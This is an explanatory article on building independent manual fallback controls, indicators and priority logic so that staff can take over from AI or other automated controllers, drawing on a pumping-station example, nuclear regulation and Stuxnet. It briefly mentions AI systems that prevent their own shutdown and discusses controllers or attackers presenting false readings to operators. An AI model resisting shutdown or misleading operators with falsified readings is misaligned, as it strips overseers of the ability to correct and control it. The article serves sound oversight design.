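# Independent manual fallback controls for taking over from AI systems

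## What is an independent manual fallback?

An independent manual fallback consists of the controls, instruments and trained staff needed to run equipment by hand when the computer system that normally runs it has failed or the staff no longer trust it. To be independent, the fallback must work without that system, its network or its sensors. Engineers have built such controls into power stations, aircraft, ships and waterworks for decades to protect against failures of ordinary automation. AI gives them another reason to do so, because a learned system can issue bad commands without showing any fault.

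For example, a pumping station might use one electric pump to lift treated water into a tank on a hill, which supplies a town by gravity. In this example, the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, the pump delivers 400 an hour and the town uses 250 an hour. A networked AI controller forecasts demand and electricity prices, and runs the pump to fill the tank when power is cheap. A heavy switch called the starter connects the pump's motor to the mains. A knob on the starter's door has three positions: hand, off and auto.

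### One control cycle

When the knob is set to auto, a sensor at the foot of the tank measures water pressure, which rises with depth, and sends the reading over the network to the controller, a program on a server in the utility's control room. The controller combines the reading with its forecast to compute whether the pump should run. If so, it sends a command over the network to the station, where a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, switches on an electrical output. That output closes the starter, and the motor turns. The motor is the actuator, the device that acts on the physical process. As the water level rises, the sensor sends a new reading and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the computers and devices in such a loop operational technology (OT). NIST, the American standards institute, also counts building automation and transport systems as OT.

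Most pumping stations operate with much less. Two vendors describe such stations without mentioning AI. AutomationDirect's *PLCs Give Wastewater Pumping Stations a Lift* (2011) describes a station that starts and stops its pumps at levels the user sets, raises an alarm when the water is too high or too low, and shows whether the pumps are in hand or auto mode. CIMON's *Water Plant Case Study* (2023) covers a Tennessee Valley utility with 32 tank and pump stations, where PLCs read the sensors and send signals to the pumps.

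A person can step in at every link of this chain. An operator can read a pressure gauge instead of trusting the sensor, change the controller's settings on a screen, pull out the network cable, or walk up to the starter and turn its knob to the hand position. The further down the chain the person acts, the fewer other components have to work. A new setting takes effect only if the screen, the server, the network and the PLC all work. The hand position, if wired properly, needs only the mains supply, the starter, the motor and the pump. The manual channel is the complete path by which a person's action reaches the equipment.

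Brake (2014), in *Automation 101*, an engineer's column on ordinary automation, points out that the hand position removes a pump from the control circuit but leaves it in the physical process. The low-level switch that would normally stop the pump no longer has any effect, so an operator can drain the supply tank and damage the pump. Brake recommends a hand mode that still runs through the controller, which blocks a manual start whenever the sensors show a dangerous condition. This makes sense for maintenance but fails as a fallback, because a faulty controller could also block the start. Trygar (2022), in *Back to Basics*, a set of training slides for water utilities, says instead that the hand position must not rely on the PLC and should go directly to a motor relay.

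Both of them address a real hazard. True hand control gives the operator full authority over the pump but removes automatic protection, so the operator has to watch the pump instead. At the town's station, a pump left running under hand control supplies 150 cubic metres an hour more than demand. A half-full tank overflows in under seven hours if nobody switches the pump off.

### How much AI controls in 2026

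The town's controller is not typical. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists examples of AI at each level of an industrial plant, and most of them advise or warn. Models check for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators. Large language models sit mainly in the business networks above the plant. Some modern PLCs, which are closest to the machinery, run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep the equipment in a known safe state. The list includes both established and potential uses and doesn't show how common each one is.

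*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) similarly describes AI's role in critical infrastructure as monitoring, predictive maintenance, and decision support. It allows for full automation of tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds. It is a position paper, though, and does not survey what operators have installed.

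Water utilities look cautious about giving AI control. According to Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations*, the engineering firm Stantec is leading a 31-month project with pilots at two American treatment plants, where AI tools will guide operators in real time but people will still run the plants. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) moves closer to AI control. Its researchers evolved neural networks that set chlorine doses across a distribution network, but only in simulation, because nobody can try out strategies on a live water supply.

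The only adoption figure at hand is weak. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* reports an estimate by the water technology company Xylem that about 15% of large water utilities use AI, with 30% expected to do so by 2026. Xylem sells such systems, and its figure does not separate control from forecasting or maintenance. The same article describes products that adjust chemical dosing in real time within scenarios that site operators define, so waterworks probably already use some AI-assisted control, though how much is unknown. CISA and its partners also expect vendors to offer more devices with built-in AI that can modify control, and they note that some devices already on sale may need an internet connection to function. The town's station is a plausible next step, but it is not typical of water stations.

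### Stopping, isolating and taking over

Suppose the controller malfunctions and switches the pump on and off every few seconds. This overheats the motor and moves hardly any water, and the tank is down to half. The operator can do four different things, all of which people tend to call "shutting it off".

An operator can press stop on her screen, but the command passes through the software that is misbehaving. If the program has hung, nothing happens. If commands are already waiting further down the line, the pump may start again, which is why a trade column in Water Online is titled *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for general-purpose AI, names the distributed nature of such systems as one reason shutdown is hard. It treats systems that actively prevent their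 own shutdown as a further and harder problem, but an ordinary crash in a pump controller is enough to make a software stop fail.

She can instead stop the pump physically, by turning the knob to off or opening the circuit breaker, and the motor then stays off whatever the software computes. This protects the motor, but the town keeps using water. Half a tank is 1,000 cubic metres, which lasts four hours, and after that the taps and fire hydrants run dry. Song and colleagues make the same point about driving, where some other system has to take over the task after a shutdown.

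Trygar describes a real wastewater plant, which he calls Zulu City, where a fault in the control system halted all the equipment. The plant needed more than three days to produce water fit for reuse again. The control system was conventional automation, but losing air would harm the bacteria in a treatment basin just as much if an AI had caused it.

Her third option is network isolation, which means disconnecting the OT from all other networks. ASD's ACSC (2026), in guidance for infrastructure operators, defines isolation as the ability to disconnect systems and continue operating independently. Isolation works well against an intruder who enters through the office network, and it would also cut off an AI service that a vendor hosts in the cloud. But the town's controller runs on a server inside the OT network, so it would stay connected to the pump and keep sending commands.

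CISA built its CI Fortify programme around a worst case in which attackers have a foothold in the operational technology (OT) network before anyone disconnects it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agency's advice to practise "the transition to manual in case isolation fails". CISA has human intruders in mind, but the advice applies equally well to a faulty AI on the local network.

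The operator could go further and disconnect the station from the control room. Then neither the AI nor anything else can reach the pump, and what the PLC does without commands depends on how somebody programmed it years ago. At Zulu City, the equipment stopped because the PLC went dormant when it lost its input.

The last measure is takeover. She, or a colleague at the station, turns the knob to hand, reads the tank level from a gauge, and runs the pump when the town needs water, for as long as the trouble lasts. Takeover replaces the controller's authority with a person's, while the other three measures at most remove the controller's authority. Trygar also describes a case of takeover at a small waterworks he calls the Town of X-Ray, where lightning badly damaged the switchgear and the control system. The newest operator, alone on shift, kept up the water pressure and all the chemical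 feeds by following written procedures, and later remarked on how easy they were to follow. This is a single anecdote from a sympathetic source, Trygar doesn't say how long the operator had to run the plant this way, and the failed system was again ordinary automation.

A utility can also put a fallback controller between the AI and the person, a simple, well-tested automatic device that takes over from the complex one. Trygar recommends float switches, which open and close as the water lifts them, as local backup for each critical process, tested at least twice a year. A float switch would run the town's pump crudely but indefinitely while the operator finds out what went wrong. The utility still needs someone who can work the pump by hand when the float sticks.

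### Common causes and safe states

A second computer is a good backup against many faults, but not against those that affect both computers. Schneider Electric's *High availability control in water and wastewater* (2026) describes pairs of identical controllers, synchronised in real time, that keep a process running when one of them breaks, for example because its power supply burns out. But a flaw in the program is present in both controllers, and synchronisation keeps giving them the same data, so both can fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more systems that should back each other up. Two copies of one AI model would be an extreme case, because they would generally compute the same wrong command from the same misleading sensor reading.

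The usual defence is diversity, which means using different designs or technologies so that one defect is unlikely to disable both the AI system and the manual fallback. A knob, a relay and copper wire have very little in common with a neural network, but both controls depend on the same mains supply, motor and pump. If the station loses power, the knob can't move water either. A fallback is independent only of particular causes of failure, so a utility has to check each cause separately.

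At Zulu City, one motherboard in the supervisory computer failed at about five in the afternoon. The equipment stopped, and the three control room monitors froze on their last image, which showed a plant in good order. The same failure took away both control of the process and the up-to-date display that might have sent someone out to the hand switches.

Shared parts are often less visible than a motherboard. ASD's ACSC lists the services that plant networks commonly get from office networks, including login, naming, storage, backup and time synchronisation. A "manual" button on a touchscreen can depend on several of these. If the login server is down, the operator cannot log in to use the button.

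The remaining concept is the safe state, a condition in which people can leave the process without causing harm. The City of Winnipeg's *Standard Control and Functionality Specification* (2007) requires equipment to revert to a safe state if a PLC fails, and defines the term as "no danger to personnel". A stopped pump meets that definition because it is safe for an electrician working on the starter, but the town is safe for only four hours with the pump stopped. Whether a state counts as safe therefore depends on who might be harmed and how long the state has to last. Some processes, such as driving in the fast lane of a motorway, have no safe state that anyone can reach quickly.

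### Three claims inside "guarantee"

Anyone who promises that a manual fallback guarantees control of the station makes three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that the equipment responds to the operator. When the operator turns the knob to "hand", the pump starts, whatever the controller is doing. This depends on wires, relays and power supplies, and staff can check much of it by turning the knob during a quiet period.

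A manual fallback also depends on the person acting correctly and in time. At Zulu City, two successive operators failed to make their walking rounds, and the stopped clock on the frozen screen did not alert them. Thirteen hours had passed when a trainee asked, at six in the morning, why the place smelled so bad and was so quiet. Any hand switches in that plant would have made no difference, even if they worked perfectly. In the pumping example, a full tank supplies the town for eight hours, so it would run out during a delay that long.

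The last claim is that the process can still be saved. Suppose a water main bursts and loses 500 cubic metres an hour, on top of the 250 the town uses. Under manual control and at full output, the pump supplies 400, so the tank loses 350 an hour. If it started half full, it would be empty in just under three hours, even if the switch worked and the operator made no mistakes. Somebody has to find the burst and close a valve before then. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point after which takeover no longer prevents harm. Noticing, travelling, deciding and acting all have to fit inside it.

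## How must the manual control path be built to be independent?

An operator can turn the knob to hand, but whether the pump starts depends on where the wires behind it lead. Two stations can have the same knob on the same starter door, and only one may have an independent manual channel.

### Two knobs that look the same

Current through the starter's coil pulls a set of heavy contacts together, which starts the motor. Every command to run the pump, whoever gives it, works by sending current through this coil.

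At the first station, the knob itself switches the coil's current. In the hand position, the current runs from a small transformer in the starter cabinet through the knob to the coil. In the auto position, it passes through an output contact on the PLC, so the program controls whether it flows. In the off position, the knob breaks both routes.

At the second station, an electrician has connected the knob to the PLC's inputs. The program reads the inputs several times a second, and when the knob is set to hand, it closes the same output contact that it uses in auto. Normally, both stations' pumps start immediately, so nobody could tell the stations apart. If the PLC has hung, lost its power supply or received a faulty program, only the pump at the first station starts.

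The second arrangement can still protect against failures of the AI server in the control room and of the network, though not of the PLC. If the server crashes or sends nonsense, the PLC can ignore it and run the pump according to the knob's setting, provided somebody programmed it to do so. Staff can find out which kind of knob they have by switching off the PLC during a quiet period and turning the knob to hand.

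Starting and stopping also need different wiring. To start a pump that the controller has stopped, the operator needs a second path for the current that bypasses the PLC's output. To stop a pump that the controller keeps running, she needs a way to break the path that the PLC uses. A hand switch wired in parallel with the PLC's output lets her start the pump but not stop it. The three-position knob at the first station lets her do both.

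A variable-speed drive, which replaces the simple starter and adjusts the motor's speed, contains its own processor. A knob wired to the drive's terminals bypasses the PLC but still depends on the drive's software. A utility that wants to avoid that software too has to install a separate starter that bypasses the drive and runs the motor at full speed.

### The downstream rule

Signals pass from the sensors through the computers to the actuator, and a manual control has to join that path downstream of anything the failure can affect. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for staff who review digital control systems for reactors, includes this rule among its checks for common-cause failure from hidden design defects.

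How far downstream the manual control must be depends on the failure. A knob wired to the PLC still works if the server crashes, but if the PLC is corrupted, the knob has to be wired to the starter's coil. If the starter's heavy contacts have welded shut, the motor keeps running whatever happens in the coil, and the operator has to open the circuit breaker that feeds it. If the pump has seized, no electrical control can help, and the operator needs a second pump. The drawback of moving the control closer to the machine is that it usually takes the operator further from the control room.

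The designers of the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted for approval in Britain, made the second station's mistake. The reactor's operators normally work at computer screens, which EDF and AREVA's *Class 3 Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2012) describes as the preferred means of control even in many accidents. These screens belong to the lowest of three safety classes, but in the original design operators used them to send some manual commands to the main protection system, which belongs to the highest class. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) lists among its significant concerns that neither the main control room nor the remote shutdown station had any manual controls or displays of the highest class. The designers then added a separate display and control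 system of that class for the manual commands to the protection system.

Ships follow the same rule for propulsion. An officer on the bridge normally sets the engine's speed through a remote control system. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires an emergency stop on the bridge that is independent of that system. A typical stop has its own wiring and cuts off the engine's fuel, so it works even if the bridge computer has frozen. But a ship without propulsion in a narrow channel is still in danger, so SOLAS also requires that the crew can control the engine locally when any part of the remote control fails. These requirements, which date from long before AI, separate stopping from takeover just as the pump's off and hand positions do.

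### What the two paths can share

A knob downstream of the controller can still fail with it if both depend on the same equipment, such as a fuse or a laptop. The table lists what a manual channel and a controller commonly share, using the pumping station as the example.

| Shared part | How sharing defeats the fallback | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One blown fuse or dead battery stops both the PLC and the hand circuit | Take the hand circuit's power from the motor's own supply, through a separate transformer and fuse |
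| Logic | The knob is only an input to the program, and the program has hung | Wire the hand position to the starter's coil, past the PLC's output |
| Communications | The manual command crosses the controller's network, which is down or under an intruder's control | Put the control at the machine, or run dedicated wires to it |
| Actuator | The starter's contacts have welded or the pump has seized, so no command has any effect | Fit a breaker that can stop the motor, and a second pump or a bypass valve |
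| Access control | The login server is down, or the only key is in an office across town | Use a mechanical lock and keep a key where the operators are |
| Maintenance tools | A technician's infected laptop alters the controller and the backup on the same visit | Use a backup without software, or separate tools that staff connect only while they work |
| Suppliers | Both systems contain the same faulty component, or the same team misunderstood the task twice | Choose different makers and design teams, and find out who made the parts inside |

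The hand circuit should draw power from the same supply as the motor. If that supply fails, the motor can't run anyway, and a separate supply for the hand circuit would be one more thing that has to work. The UK EPR follows this logic on a larger scale. Its safety equipment sits in four electrically separate divisions, and EDF's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* requires the backup controls in each division to draw power from the same division as the machinery they operate. Within a division, each backup cabinet has two feeds, one of alternating current and one of direct current.

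Maintenance tools are easy to miss because they don't appear on a diagram of the plant in operation. When an applicant relies on two different halves of one digital system to back each other up, the NRC wants its reviewers to check that the halves share no power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could disable the safety function. Reviewers also check engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect both halves. According to EDF and AREVA's *Class 1 Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012), the maintenance computer in the UK EPR's main protection system is not permanently connected, and someone has to activate a release key before it can change any settings.

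Separating suppliers is harder than separating cables. The UK EPR at first relied on two computer platforms with different names, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation pointed out that one company had originally developed both. The designers later added a backup, and EDF specifies that its power supply modules come from a different organisation than the one that designed the modules for the two main computer systems. A water utility could likewise ask who developed its AI controller and its fallback, and who designed the power supplies for each. If one vendor supplies both and services them with the same laptop over the same remote connection, they have a lot in common even if the fallback contains no AI.

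### Priority logic

Two paths that lead to one actuator can carry opposite commands. Priority logic is the circuit or program that decides which command takes effect.

The simplest rule is that the latest command takes effect. At the pumping station, the controller would override the operator within seconds, because it resends its command on every cycle. Another rule ranks the sources, so that one system or person always prevails. A third ranks the commands, so that whichever one moves the equipment towards its safe state prevails, whatever its source.

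The first knob applies the second rule and gives the person priority. In the hand position, it disconnects the controller from the coil, so it doesn't need to compare commands. SOLAS similarly allows only one station at a time to control a ship's engine remotely. The crew can transfer control between the bridge and the engine room only from the engine room side, so nobody on the bridge can take control back from an engineer who is working on the engine.

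Reactors also have automatic backups, and their ranking against the main safety system is disputed. A 2020 draft of the American guidance gave the main safety system priority over a shared priority module as long as the main system was operable and available. Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020), an engineering firm that commented on the draft, called this technically incorrect. Because a design defect can stay hidden, the main system may look available when it can't do its job. It then keeps its priority and can block the backup when the plant needs it. The firm wanted priority to go to the command that moves the plant towards the safe state.

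This objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to AI. A learned controller that issues confident but wrong commands will pass any check of whether it is running, so a fallback that can act only after the controller is declared faulty is useless in that case.

But safe-state priority also has a weakness, because someone must decide in advance which state is safe. The town's pump has no such state, since the tank eventually either empties or overflows. Reactor components can pose the same difficulty. The 2024 text of the NRC guidance gives safety and protection functions priority over ordinary control. It also notes that some components have more than one safe state, and that reviewers should consider whether the priority scheme describes all of them. Where neither state is always safe, a selector that gives a person full authority is probably the better choice, although that person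 then becomes responsible for every move.

Whichever rule the designer picks, all commands must pass through a shared part. In the UK EPR, EDF places the priority equipment at the lowest level of the control architecture, with the switchgear and actuators and below every automation system. This satisfies the downstream rule, but it also means that a faulty priority module can block commands from the main protection system, its backup and the operator. If every module on the plant has the same design, one defect could block commands to many pumps and valves at once.

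The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore demanded a detailed justification for components shared by multiple lines of protection, including the priority modules. The designers' proposals included using diverse modules, so that one defect would be less likely to disable them all. The pump's knob is also a priority module, and a corroded contact inside it can interrupt both manual and automatic control. The knob's advantage is that an electrician can understand the whole device and replace it in an hour.

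### Hardwired or digital backup

The knob at the first station is hardwired, meaning its command travels through wires and switches without any software. Regulators disagree about whether an independent manual control must be built this way.

Revision 9 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, published in May 2024, rests on four points that the agency's commissioners approved a year earlier. Points 1 to 3 require an applicant to look for defects that could disable a digital safety system throughout the plant, and to show that such a failure can be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. Point 4 requires that operators have displays and controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it.

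These controls must let operators start each critical safety function with a command to a whole system, without operating its valves and pumps one by one. For present reactors, the NRC's examples of these functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, maintaining the amount of coolant, and isolating the containment building and keeping it intact. The controls "do not have to be safety grade or hardwired", so a second digital system of ordinary industrial quality could qualify. But the equipment must still be good enough to work in the accident concerned, and older standards that bind some plants require certain manual controls to match the quality of the safety system.

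An applicant may also propose a different approach to Point 4, such as placing the controls outside the main control room, if the plant's design offers a comparable level of safety. The NRC still expects most of its criteria to apply wherever the equipment is. The manual actions must be feasible and reliable, trained operators must have approved procedures for them, and the controls must be independent and diverse. An applicant can depart from these criteria too, but must show that operators can still start and monitor the critical functions.

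Britain reached the opposite decision on the UK EPR. In April 2009, the Office for Nuclear Regulation raised a formal issue about the reactor's control systems. It considered the architecture overly complex, with highly interconnected systems. Systems in lower safety classes could send data and permissions to those in higher classes, whereas in British practice online data usually flows only outwards from a safety system. The regulator also thought the designers' reliability claims for the two computer platforms would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. When the designers assumed lower reliability, the plant's estimated risk rose close to or beyond the regulator's limits.

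To close that gap, they committed to another layer of protection, a Non-Computerised Safety System. In the 2012 design EDF describes, the system shuts down the reactor and starts some of the emergency equipment automatically if all the computerised controls fail. It also gives operators the manual commands to bring the plant to a stable, non-hazardous state and hold it there until staff recover the computers. Its outputs run directly to the switchgear of the safety equipment. The only computer in it is a gateway that sends the system's status to the normal screens over a one-way link.

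One requirement in the EDF document is stricter than anything in Point 4. A computer fault must not be able to prevent the backup from operating when the plant needs it, so the backup may not rely on computers to work. This requirement has to cover even small links between them. For example, one of the computer systems sends the backup a "life signal" that shows whether the system is running, and this signal is part of what allows the switch to backup mode. A computer that malfunctions while still signalling that it is running must not be able to prevent that switch.

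The argument for the American policy is that a backup need not be hardwired, as long as no single failure can disable both it and the main system. A digital backup with different hardware, software and makers may meet that requirement. The NRC notes that its staff have approved several kinds of solution and that there may be no single one that suits every plant. A digital system can also check itself continuously, while a broken wire in an idle hardwired panel may go unnoticed for months.

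Equipment in daily use has a similar advantage, because the NRC requires less proof of quality for an ordinary control system that runs all the time than for one on standby. Nuclear Automation Engineering wanted the same treatment for manual controls that operators use frequently, because faults in them soon show. The firm also raised cost, objecting to wording that would have required manual controls inside the main safety system to be independent of the automation there. It argued that a separate backup already covers the loss of both.

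It is difficult to prove that two programs have no defect in common. The NRC acknowledges that design defects can survive verification and testing, and that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. An applicant who wants to rule out a defect by testing alone has to try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. Nuclear Automation Engineering remarked that a single analogue input has infinitely many values, so testing a system with one would never end. A hardwired backup runs no software, so it can't share a software defect with the main system and the proof is unnecessary. A fire, a shared sensor or a mistaken idea of what the plant needs can still defeat both systems.

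The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the American guidance sets out what any applicant must show, while the British regulator judged one particular design. The UK EPR already had a digital backup, since each of its two computer platforms covered for a failure of the other, and the hardwired system was there in case both failed. Point 4 would allow an American plant to install the same thing. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) reports that countries differ over analogue and digital backups and haven't agreed how much diversity is enough.

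All these arguments concern conventional software. With an AI controller, the case for a simple digital backup is stronger in one respect, because a short program that runs the pump from two float switches has almost no logic in common with a neural network. Two float switches have only four combinations of positions, so staff can test all of them and every change from one to another. The program's independence then depends on everything around it, such as the PLC it runs on, the network that can reach it and the laptop that can reprogram it.

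For a single pump, a wired knob is still the easier choice, because a few metres of wire cost little and a utility can prove the knob's independence in an afternoon. In a plant with hundreds of actuators, operators wouldn't have time to turn a knob for each one. Such a plant would do better to wire only the few functions that people must be able to perform by hand, as the designers of the UK EPR did, and leave the rest to a fallback controller.

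### What a manual channel costs

Adding a manual path to the actuator creates another way for it to operate by mistake. Moisture in the hand switch could start the town's pump at night and overflow the tank. Engineers call this spurious operation, and in a reactor it can interrupt production or start an accident. Under the NRC guidance, reviewers should therefore consider the effects of both false commands and commands that fail to arrive.

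In the EDF design, a precaution against false commands makes the backup depend on power. The backup's final outputs need current to act, so that a power loss or a cut wire doesn't trip the reactor needlessly. But a power loss would also prevent the backup from acting when the plant needs it, which is one reason the design includes uninterruptible supplies. Inside the system, the opposite applies. A lost signal counts as a demand to act, and duplicate circuits keep single faults from causing false trips. The pump's starter coil also needs current to act, so a broken wire leaves the pump stopped. This protects the motor but leaves the town without the pump.

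The next drawback is the risk of unauthorised use. A knob on a cabinet door has no password, so anyone who gets through the fence can turn it. A padlock keeps out vandals, but it also delays an operator who has brought the wrong key. On the UK EPR's backup panel, an operator has to confirm a manual command with a separate release button, so an accidental press can't start a safety system. The whole panel also stays inactive until somebody enables it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asked the designers to justify why the controls couldn't be active during normal operation. Each lock or enabling step makes misuse less likely but uses some of the time available to take over.

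A designer can also restore some of the protection that hand control removes. At the pumping station, a float switch in the hand circuit could stop the motor when the supply tank runs low, without relying on the PLC. If the float sticks, however, it blocks the manual start just as a faulty controller would. The operator would then need a way to bypass the switch, and someone would have to make sure she removes the bypass afterwards.

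Finally, the hardwired panel needs upkeep. It sits unused on most days, so its faults stay hidden until somebody tests it or needs it. EDF plans to test the whole channel, from the control on the panel to the movement of the valve or pump. When the running plant can't tolerate that movement, staff block the final signal, test only as far as the block, and leave the rest for a shutdown. The backup also needs enough spare channels to keep working while one is being tested, which adds more cabinets to maintain.

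Ordinary improvements can also remove independence. The NRC warns that digital modifications can link functions that were previously in separate equipment. At the pumping station, a contractor might replace the old starter with a variable-speed drive to save electricity, and connect the existing knob to an input on the PLC because that takes less wiring. The door would look the same, and the pump would still start when the contractor turned the knob to hand at the end of the job, even though the knob now depended on the PLC.

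## How do operators know when to take over and what the process is doing?

A knob wired straight to the starter's coil only helps an operator who has a reason to turn it. Suppose the town's tank is 80% full when the level reading freezes inside the controller, so the controller leaves the pump off. The control room screen gets its level from the controller, so it also stays at 80% while the town draws 250 cubic metres an hour. The tank runs dry in a little over six hours, even though the operator could have started the pump with the knob at any time.

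The operator has to notice that something is wrong, find out how much water the tank really holds, and see whether the pump moves water once she has turned the knob. One instrument rarely does all of this well. A precise gauge on the tank doesn't help if nobody is looking at it, so she also needs an alarm that can wake someone at night, which needn't be precise. The gauge is also slow to confirm a manual start, because the pump adds only 150 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. If the tank is four metres deep, its level rises 30 centimetres an hour. The motor's current and the pressure at the pump's outlet change within seconds.

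For each need, she should have at least one independent indication, which is a reading that doesn't pass through the controller or its sensors.

### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure from the reactor's cooling system. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Anyone who relied on the light would have believed the valve was shut. The plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

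The operators could have stopped the leak manually at any time by closing a block valve further along the same pipe. BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* reports that they closed it after about two hours and 22 minutes. Until then, hot drain pipes, falling coolant pressure, rising radiation and a filling sump all pointed to a leak, but no instrument combined these signs to show clearly the relief valve's position or the amount of coolant. Because they misunderstood the plant's condition, the operators also manually cut back the emergency water injection. The Commission concluded that such errors helped turn a minor incident into a serious accident. It blamed deficient training as well, so a better indicator light might not have been enough.

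No AI was involved, but the town's pump could have the same flaw. A "running" lamp connected to the PLC's output shows only that the PLC has sent a command. A lamp connected to a spare contact on the starter shows that the starter has closed. An ammeter shows that the motor is drawing current, and a pressure gauge on the outlet shows that the pump is pushing water. Readings taken further from the command can reveal more failures.

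After the accident, the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* called for control-room position indicators for these valves. The American rule, listed in the NRC's *References and Guidance*, specifies "direct indication". EPRI, the American electric utilities' research institute, evaluated one method that doesn't use the valve's control circuit. Technicians attach sensitive microphones to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe, where escaping steam is much louder than the background noise.

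### Stuxnet's false readings

The light at Three Mile Island was accurate but didn't show what operators needed to know. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, falsified the readings themselves. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes how the worm took control of both the centrifuges and the control room displays, which went on showing normal operation. The attack depended on the false displays, because operators who saw the real state of the machines would have intervened.

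The centrifuges worked in linked groups called cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. Up to 10% of the centrifuges failed in a normal year. Staff who found broken machines could therefore attribute them to ordinary failure, and nothing on the displays gave them reason to doubt this.

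Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that the usual advice after Stuxnet, which was to disconnect plants from outside networks, run antivirus software and install security patches, was based on a misunderstanding of how the attack worked. Disconnecting a plant doesn't correct a false display when the cause is already inside, and extra screens don't help if they take their data from the same computer. The operator needs a reading that doesn't pass through that computer.

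A faulty AI controller could mislead operators even without an attacker. For example, if a designer lets it fill gaps in the sensor data with its own estimates, the screen might show them as measurements. Such an accident would probably leave a contradiction somewhere, such as a tank shown as full while people in the town complain of low pressure, whereas an attacker can choose false readings that agree with one another.

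Adams and colleagues tested whether operators can cope with such deception. Two licensed reactor operators worked through a series of accidents in a full-scale simulator, and in four of them the researchers replaced the true readings with normal-looking ones. Two of the four involved a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The simulated core had enough cooling every time. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit their actions, and once joked that it could be a cyberattack, but they mostly followed their written procedures.

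This result is mildly encouraging, but automatic safety systems also acted during the accidents, so the operators' actions don't fully explain it. The researchers tested only one crew, and it was smaller than a normal shift. The operators missed having a colleague out in the plant to report what was happening there.

### Choosing a minimum set of readings

A designer can decide which readings to duplicate by listing the decisions that people must make during a takeover, and then the readings each decision needs. Duplicating every reading in a plant would be expensive and would give operators more to watch. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.97*, on instruments for reactor accidents, takes a similar approach. It calls for the readings that operators need to carry out manual actions planned in advance and to determine whether the safety systems are working. The NRC's 2024 guidance applies the same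 independence test to these readings as to the manual controls.

At the pumping station, four decisions need only three readings:

| Decision | Reading | Independent source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I take over? | Tank level, compared with the screen | Gauge at the foot of the tank, with its own connection to the water | A blocked or frozen connection holds an old reading |
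| Should the pump run now? | Tank level | The same gauge | The level changes slowly, so a brief look doesn't reveal the trend |
| Has the motor started? | Motor current | Ammeter on the starter door, fed from the motor's cable | A motor with a broken shaft coupling still draws some current |
| Is the pump moving water? | Outlet pressure | Mechanical gauge between the pump and its non-return valve | Pressure is also high when someone has left the outlet valve shut |

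The water in the hilltop tank keeps the pipe beyond the non-return valve under pressure even when the pump is off. A pressure gauge there could falsely reassure the operator, as the light did at Three Mile Island.

An operator learns more from current and pressure together than from either alone. With a typical centrifugal pump, normal values for both mean that water is flowing. High pressure with low current suggests a closed valve. If both are low, the pump has probably lost its water supply or its coupling has broken. Low pressure with high current suggests that water is escaping through a burst pipe nearby.

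She also needs to know whether the fallback is available. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Task I.D* recommended a study of whether more reactors needed displays showing when someone had bypassed or disabled a safety system. For the pump, a lamp could show that the knob is set to off, because an electrician who forgets to turn it back leaves the controller disabled without having touched the software.

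### The limits of gauges, sensors and direct observation

A mechanical gauge needs no power or network, but someone has to be there to read it. The tank gauge is on the hill and the other instruments are at the station, so an operator working alone can't watch them all. She needs a colleague on the phone or a second display of the tank level at the station. Gauges also stick and drift, and staff may not notice if they normally look only at the screen.

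A separate electronic sensor can send its reading to the control room and raise an alarm, which a gauge can't do. It must be as independent of the PLC as the hand circuit, with its own power, cable and display. It should also have its own connection to the tank, since ice in a shared pipe would make both sensors read wrong. If the two readings differ, the operator knows something is wrong but not which reading to believe. A third sensor or a trip to the tank can show which is right.

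Direct observation depends least on equipment. Someone can open the hatch and look at the water, or listen to the pump. At Trygar's Zulu City plant, the monitors had frozen, but the problem could be detected from the smell and the silence. However, people can't look inside a reactor or a buried pipe, and a visit shows only the current state, so someone who sees a half-full tank can't tell that it was full four hours ago.

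### False alarms and late alarms

Independent readings are of little use if nobody compares them with the screen, so a utility might install a simple alarm that sounds when the two disagree. If the controller fails dangerously once every two years and the alarm sounds by mistake once a month, operators get 24 false alarms for each real one. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 96% of the time, so she learns to ignore the real one too.

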